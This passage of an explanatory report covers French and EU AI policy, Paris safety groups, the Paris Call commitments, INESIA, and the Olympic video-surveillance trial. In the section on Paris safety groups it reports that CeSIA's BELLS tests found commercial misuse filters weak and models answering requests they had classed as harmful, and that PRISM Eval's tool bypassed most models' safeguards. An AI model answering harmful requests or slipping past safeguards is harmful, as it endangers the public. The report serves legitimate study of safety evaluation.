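The United States was outside UNESCO when other countries adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. The departure doesn't change American companies' legal duties, because the Recommendation created none. But the departure costs UNESCO about 8% of its budget and removes the government with the most influence over frontier developers. It also weakens the main argument for soft standards, since the United States is leaving an organisation whose AI rules it could have ignored without penalty.

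France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to connect researchers with governments. Its secretariat was at the OECD, and Inria hosted one of its centres of expertise in Paris, which supported work on employment and small firms' use of AI. In July 2024 the members agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI programme under the GPAI name. GPAI mostly produced reports. In 2023 some of its experts argued that developers should have to provide a way of detecting a model's output before releasing the model. The EU AI Act now requires companies to mark AI-generated content, although lawmakers had also heard the idea from others.

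### France, Mistral and the EU AI Act

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to impose duties on developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. Mistral had pressed for this with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become its adviser and shareholder.

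Mensch argued that the law should regulate products because a model's danger depends on how people use it. He also argued that heavy regulation of the models themselves would entrench the large American companies. His opponents replied that a small firm building on someone else's model cannot find or fix dangerous abilities inside it, so nobody would be responsible for doing so unless the law required it of the model's developer.

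The law the EU agreed in December 2023 kept binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and summarise its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But France and Mistral won lighter duties for open models without systemic risk, and codes of practice as one way to comply.

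The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that Mistral's 2023 models did not reach. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so Mistral Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, would exceed that threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so Large 4 may well exceed the threshold.

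In February 2024, weeks after member states had approved the EU's AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament complained that appeals to support a European champion had also benefited an American company. The investment was small, but its timing hurt Mistral's credibility in Brussels.

In July 2025 Mistral's Mensch joined more than forty European executives in asking the EU to delay the law's main duties by two years, but the same month Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models. The transparency and copyright chapters of the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* are for all developers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, people who worked on the safety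 chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world. Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the safety chapter, but both remain subject to the law.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. By September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under the Act, according to Levy's *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (2026), an article on a small French news site. If Levy is right, the law has given a public body a regular role in testing, which companies previously granted voluntarily. But laws can weaken too, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

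### CeSIA and the Paris safety community

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is the main Paris organisation arguing for binding limits. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Florent Berthet and others founded it in 2024 out of EffiSciences, a student-led association. It began with about eight employees and depends on philanthropic grants, as most groups in this field do. Its staff teach an accredited course on AI safety at the École normale supérieure. The founders also created ML4Good, a series of free ten-day courses that teach programmers how language models work and how they can fail. The courses have since run in Germany, Brazil and other countries.

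CeSIA's best-known technical work is BELLS, a test of the safeguards, or filters, that companies put around language models to catch dangerous requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) uses it to compare commercial filters with ordinary language models. The test included harmful and harmless questions, some of them disguised with known tricks. The ordinary models, simply asked whether each question was harmful, did much better than the filters. Yet they often answered questions they had classed as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has a safeguard even if the safeguard hardly works, which is a reason for outside testing whether or not the law requires it.

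In September 2025 CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports on a poll in which 75% of respondents feared losing control of some AI systems. Large majorities across the political spectrum backed red lines, stricter liability, and compulsory audits and incident reports. The poll is evidence against the claim that voters want deregulation, though it can't show that the rules would work.

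Other Paris groups work on narrower tasks. SaferAI grades companies' risk management. In its first ratings, in October 2024, Anthropic scored highest with 2.2 out of 5, and Mistral was among those rated "very weak". PRISM Eval, a start-up, builds software that searches automatically for ways around a model's safeguards. In 2025 it reported that the software had bypassed the safeguards of 37 of 41 models on every harmful task in its test, but that some models took over 300 times as much effort to break as others. The difference in effort is more useful to a regulator, because almost every model would fail a pass-or-fail test.

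Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, wants a treaty to halt the AI race. It called a march for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese embassy. Boero (2026) described the route as highly symbolic in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.

These groups quarrelled early on with the government's AI commission, chaired by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, which reported in March 2024. Critics thought its report dealt too briefly with catastrophic risks, and noted that Mensch, O and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, were among its members. The commission said it wanted to avoid both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism. It had reason to include people who had built AI systems, and it proposed a world organisation to evaluate AI. But members with a financial interest in light regulation were poorly placed to judge how much regulation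 the risks required.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI safety and security is a better test of voluntary commitments than the older standards, because frontier developers signed it themselves. On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

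The table lists the commitments in order, using the Dutch government's full-text copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

| Subject | What the signatories promise | Room left by the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | All will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | No date and no limits on acceptable risk |
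| Publication | All will publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | "Non-sensitive" findings only |
| Safety standards | All will comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | Little effect where an authority has set none |
| Liability | Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | No promise to legislate |
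| Disclosure | Developers will disclose abilities, limitations and known risks, and support outside evaluation | Outside evaluation only "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Developers will build in ways to stop a model, even during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Open weights | Developers acknowledge the danger of people stripping out safeguards | No specific measure |
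| Company governance | Developers will work on clear structures with independent oversight, and recognise that internal researchers need protection | No date |
| Incidents | All commit to sharing information and to early warning systems | Signatories will only explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels, free from reprisals | Limited to concerns about systemic risks |

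The shutdown promise is the most concrete, and it covers models that the public never sees. It is weakest for open models, because Mistral cannot switch off a dangerous model that customers have already downloaded. The promise on standards depends on binding law, so it largely repeats a legal duty in the EU and has no effect in a country without standards.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first countries to sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. By the next day the Dutch list included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but it left out the civil society groups and, without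 explanation, Sakana AI. The wording had also changed. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent's presence shows that Washington was willing to discuss the subject, but it would not sign even a text this loose. That counts against the claim that voluntary standards bring in reluctant states, although they did bring in three large American companies whose government stayed out.

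CeSIA objects that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Its wording supports both criticisms. The declaration gives nobody the job of checking compliance and sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments. CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* recounts that governments at the Seoul summit had recognised that they must help identify the thresholds at which risks become severe. The Paris Call, signed seven weeks before the Red Lines campaign's deadline, contains no thresholds.

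The signatories argue that no state or company can manage these risks alone and that common methods have to come first. A regulator can't enforce a limit on a model's hacking ability before experts agree on how to measure it. Macron listed independent public assessments, faster alerts and responsible developers as the priorities, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Britain, which refused to sign the 2025 summit statement, signed the Paris Call and wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). SaferAI's signature also suggests that some safety advocates consider the call a useful step.

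Some of the companies want more than voluntary promises. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for worldwide regulation, as *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »* reports. That same week, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of the most advanced systems. France was not among those countries, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, although the Paris Call cites their appeal with approval.

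On 10 November, the day after the Paris Call, another government commission recommended binding rules to Macron. Its report, published by the Élysée, is mainly about the effects of chatbots on users, especially children. Its strictest proposal would require consumer systems, but not professional tools, to pass an evaluation before going on sale, as medicines do, according to Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a press article. Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reports that Macron wanted a ban wherever AI threatens children. He appears willing to impose binding rules on companies to protect children while relying on voluntary commitments for frontier risks.

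### INESIA

The common evaluations in the Paris Call need public bodies able to carry them out. France's is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. The think tank Institut Montaigne had earlier called for a French AI authority, warning in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore. The government chose a lighter structure. INESIA, which opened on 31 January 2025, is a network of four existing bodies (LNE, 2025). They are ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria; PEReN, the state's team of digital platform experts; and LNE itself, a measurement and testing laboratory that has carried out more than 1,500 AI evaluations.

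The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry lead the network. INESIA can test models and advise the government, but it has no power of its own to demand access to a model, block a release or fine a company. In the *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), ministers presented INESIA as a first in Europe, which is true only if Britain is excluded. Building on existing bodies saved time and gave INESIA experienced staff, though they also have other work. In September 2026, Inria added a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

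INESIA published its first results on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents them as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety. Evaluation is a sensible choice because it costs far less than training a frontier model. But INESIA's influence will depend on whether developers give it early access and whether it will publish unfavourable results about a French company.

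### What would settle the question

A published evaluation would be good evidence for voluntary commitments if it named the model, described a serious failure and led the developer to fix the failure without a legal order. Such a report by INESIA on Mistral would be especially convincing, because the French state is an investor in the company.

The evidence would be even stronger if a developer kept a promise that put it at a disadvantage, for instance by holding back a finished model after an outside test while a competitor released its own. The record since Seoul is less encouraging. OpenAI listed five safety reports it had published for new systems by the time of the Paris summit, but it had its own reasons to publish them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking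 its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

To prove that binding rules work, the European Commission would also have to use its new powers to make a large developer change its model, not just file more paperwork. Google and Meta are a useful comparison because they must obey the AI Act but did not sign the Paris Call. If they disclose as much in Europe as OpenAI and Anthropic, which did sign, the law is probably responsible. If the signatories also accept outside tests and publish the results where no law requires it, the Paris Call has had an effect beyond the law's.

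## Algorithmic video surveillance from the 2024 Olympics onwards

France's law of 19 May 2023 limited what the surveillance software for the 2024 Olympics could detect, set an end date for the trial and required an independent evaluation. The evaluators reported in January 2025 that the software had rarely led anyone to intervene. Parliament has since extended the trial twice, and the dispute is about whether the evidence justified the extensions.

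### How the system works

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses camera images in real time and alerts an operator to predefined types of event. The supplier first trains it on short video clips, for instance of people falling. The versions France tested did not keep learning after installation. Technicians then calibrate each camera by drawing a zone on its image, choosing the events to detect there and setting a threshold, such as more than five people per square metre.

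The cameras send their images to a server, where software alerts an operator if it detects one of the chosen events. The alert gives the camera, the time and the kind of event, but does not mark the person or object that triggered it. The operator therefore has to search the image, often using neighbouring cameras, and then decide whether to send someone. At RATP, which runs the Paris metro, operators in a separate room made a first check and passed serious cases to the security control post. These details come from the official evaluation committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

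A decree of 28 August 2023, issued under the law, lists the eight kinds of event:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires breaking out

The law banned facial recognition and all other biometric identification. Police and transport companies could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use, for no more than a month. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, accepted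 these safeguards in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), but added that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

### The case for the cameras and the case against

The government's main argument for algorithmic video surveillance was that the Games would produce more images than people could usefully watch, a claim that the LDH's *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024) attributes to the interior ministry. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains but only a few dozen video operators. Security failures at the Champions League final in May 2022 strengthened the case, and both a government report and a Senate inquiry then recommended software to monitor crowds. The transport companies also wanted help with abandoned luggage. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around some 14,000 objects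 a year, which can stop trains.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, told the evaluators that the Games were a pretext for legalising the technology and that the authorities already planned to make it permanent. It objects to software that analyses how people behave in public, and argues that a person's silhouette may count as biometric data. The LDH, a human rights league, says gait may count too. The LDH also feared that operators would simply obey the machine and that the authorities would put fewer staff on the ground. The CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from the national human rights commission, also raises the concern that operators will simply obey the machine, which it calls automation bias.

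The Comité d'évaluation rejected the argument that the software is biometric, because it detects a human shape without identifying anyone. But an alert can still lead an operator to track that person by eye from camera to camera.

The data protection authority, the CNIL, took a position between the two sides. In July 2022 it said that such software changed the degree and nature of surveillance, and that only a specific law, passed after a democratic debate, could allow the police to use it. It called the government's 2023 bill a turning point. After the law passed, the CNIL advised on how to test the products and inform the public, and operators had to send it a commitment to comply before each use. In a 2019 discussion of facial recognition, it had warned that trials must not be used to accustom people to intrusive surveillance. La Quadrature shares that worry but wants the technology stopped,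 while the CNIL asked for legal limits.

### From the first tests to the Games

The interior ministry invited bids in August 2023. LNE, the testing laboratory that now belongs to INESIA, tested five competing products on footage the ministry had made. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for public transport, and Videtics for the south-east. A third supplier won the rest of the country, where nobody used its product. Cannes was the only town to take part, and the Paris police, RATP and SNCF all tested only Wintics's product. The state had paid the suppliers about €880,000 by January 2025, and the transport companies and Cannes had to reimburse it for their share.

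The Paris police began calibrating the software in March 2024 at a Depeche Mode concert. The first live use came in April, around a Black Eyed Peas concert. By the end of December, the operators had used it at 33 events, including the Roland-Garros tennis tournament, the Cannes film festival, the Olympics and the Paralympics.

The Comité d'évaluation counts about 70 places and 800 cameras. The camera figure is the sum of the most cameras each operator ran at once: about 190 for the police, 300 each for RATP and SNCF, and 17 in Cannes. The number of cameras involved was higher, because RATP alone rotated the software through 830 during the Olympics.

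The police used the software least during the Olympics, its most important intended use. They connected fewer than ten cameras at most of their sites, and one of these watched a side entrance that officers were already guarding. One police operator told the evaluators that the technology was perhaps the future, but not the present. The operators had had only about four months to calibrate the system, and commanders preferred familiar methods and exceptional numbers of officers.

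### What the evaluation found

The evaluation committee included members of parliament and independent experts, but also representatives of the police, RATP and SNCF. The table combines the committee's assessments with the operators' main counts. A false alert is an alert for an event that had not happened.

| Kind of event | Alerts | Committee's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | RATP, Olympics: 1,546 (324 false); SNCF, whole trial: 893 (233 false) | Good, and among the most useful |
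| Wrong direction | Police, Paralympics: 21 (none false) | Good, and among the most useful |
| Crowd density | Police, Paralympics: 401 (42 false); RATP, Olympics: 346 (41 false) | Good, but staff nearby would probably have noticed anyway |
| Crowd movement | Police, Paralympics: 2 (none false); RATP, Olympics: none | Too few cases to judge |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics: 193 (151 false); SNCF, whole trial: 629 (423 false) | Very uneven |
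| Weapons | Cannes only, no separate count | Poor at first, then better |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics: 7 (3 false) | Very poor |
| Person on the ground | No separate count | Very poor; the police gave up on it after calibration |

Many errors had simple causes. A person standing near the edge of a platform could appear in a flat image to be on the track. In Cannes, the software mistook outstretched arms for guns and missed some guns that police officers were carrying. It also sometimes classed people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. The committee found no discrimination in practice, but warned that this error could expose homeless people to more checks if someone used the software for other purposes.

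Even correct alerts seldom led to action. RATP received 1,569 of them during the Olympics and passed 14 to its control post. It claims 62 interventions over the whole trial, but the Comité d'évaluation describes these as cases referred for a further check, only a few of which led to an intervention. SNCF sent staff seven times, six of them for intrusions. The police say that 55 alerts at the Paralympics led their control room to act, while the committee attributes only one police intervention to the software. This was at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris. The site was too large to patrol constantly, but officers on bicycles could arrive quickly.

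The software may still have been useful despite these low numbers. One SNCF alert was for a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who had been crawling under a locomotive. Preventing a single death would justify many wasted checks. But the Games were a poor test of such benefits, because staff were almost everywhere.

#### A worked example: abandoned luggage

During the Olympics, SNCF's cameras produced 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 (62%) were false, mostly because the software mistook station furniture, reflections or puddles for luggage. Another 81 (30%) were for cleaning equipment. The other 21 (8%) were useful.

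At one minute each, the 270 alerts would have taken four and a half hours to check over the whole Olympics. SNCF needed no extra staff, and its operators said the false alerts did not bother them. But it was looking for abandoned objects on only 161 of the 11,000 cameras in the region's stations. If all 11,000 produced alerts at the same rate, operators would get about 18,400 alerts, some 17,000 of them useless, and need more than 300 hours to check them.

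At the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras overloaded the single officer on each shift with 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute, day and night. Nearly a third went unchecked, and none of the others required intervention. The town raised the alert thresholds for later events, and its officers became much more positive about the system.

#### The law and the public

The Comité d'évaluation found no breach of the constitution or of European law, and thought the system probably fell outside the "high-risk" category of the EU AI Act. It did find one serious lapse. The prefect of police signed the authorisation for the start of the Olympics on 25 July 2024 but published it five days later, which made it harder to challenge in court.

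Many of the posters about the trial were too small for the public to notice, and only 32 people visited SNCF's web page about it during the Olympics. In a poll of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% supported AI cameras that cannot identify anyone, although 62% thought AI would make general surveillance seem normal. As their first priority for public safety, 38% chose more police on the street and 18% chose AI video.

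### How a temporary trial reached 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial in spring 2025, through an amendment to a bill on transport security. On 24 April the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the amendment in decision 2025-878 DC because it had no link, even indirect, to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, *Contribution extérieure*, 2025). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether an extension would be justified. By then the trial's legal authorisation had expired.

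The government tried again to extend the trial through article 35 of its bill for the 2030 Winter Games, which the Assemblée nationale debated in its 2025–26 session. This time it succeeded, and the trial could continue until 2027, still more than two years before the Games that were supposed to justify the extension. The government's Olympic delegation had a better argument for preparing early, which was that mountain venues are large and unfenced, like the site at Vaires-sur-Marne where the software had been most useful.

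The third attempt came in 2026 with the "RIPOST" law on public order. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) shows that senators debated the measure on 20 May, as article 19 of the bill, and that it prolonged the trial and widened its scope. La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the law, reports in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that article 50 of the final version extends the trial to 2030 and covers the surroundings of buildings and public places that are particularly exposed, permanently or in exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious violence. Authorisations can last three months instead of one, and prefects can renew them for as long as the threat persists. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld almost all of the law that summer in decision 2026-915 DC.

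La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of "small steps", and the sequence of extensions supports that description. The group also expects near-permanent surveillance in some places. Whether that happens depends on how strictly prefects review each renewal and on a list of buildings that the government had not published by September 2026. The Conseil's 2023 condition about ending authorisations would offer much less protection at a large station, which may remain exposed for years, than at a concert, which ends after a few hours.

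On 16 February 2026 deputies approved a bill for a similar trial against theft in shops (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse*, 2026). The bill has not become law, and negotiators from the two chambers kept a similar measure out of the RIPOST law. In Toulouse, municipal police tested software from a company called Orasio until February 2026. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) describes the test as falling in a legal grey area. Orasio's co-founder has said that the company is technically ready to search for a known face in real time if the law ever allows it. The 2023 law banned facial recognition, and none of this shows that Parliament will permit it.

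### Did the evidence support an extension?

Few official reviewers claimed that the trial had proved its worth. Dumortier (2026) notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that both parliamentarians and the evaluation committee thought the software had contributed little to the security of the Games. A report from the Assemblée nationale called it an interesting tool but said it was too early to judge. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) reviewed the trial for the Sénat in *Rapport d'information*, and the Sénat's summary of their work concludes that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The summary also concludes that several points favoured a longer trial, including that all the users valued the technology and that the evaluators had found no violation of civil liberties.

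Users' support for the software and its compliance with the law do not show that it makes people safer. Users had an interest in keeping a tool they hoped would improve, and a system can comply with the law without being useful. A stronger reason for continuing was that the first trial had been too short. Operators got better results as they learned to place and calibrate the cameras, but the rule limiting use to particular events kept interrupting that work. This supports longer tests at a few fixed sites, especially for detecting intrusions on railway tracks, but not adding new kinds of places before a second evaluation. The evidence that the software could detect fires or falls was poor enough to justify dropping those uses until a product passes laboratory tests.

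A better trial would first count the events the software misses. The operators rarely checked for these, so nobody knows how many there were. The Comité d'évaluation had wanted staff to leave bags in stations or walk into forbidden areas to see whether the software raised an alert. Reviewers could also watch a random sample of recordings in full.

SNCF could measure the benefit by switching the software on and off in alternate weeks at the same stations, with normal staffing, and comparing how quickly operators found intruders and how long trains stopped. It could also run several suppliers' products on the same images, which the Paris trial never did. The evaluators would also need to record whom guards approached after an alert, and whether operators rejected false alerts planted among the real ones. Parliament would have to decide beforehand which results would end the trial.
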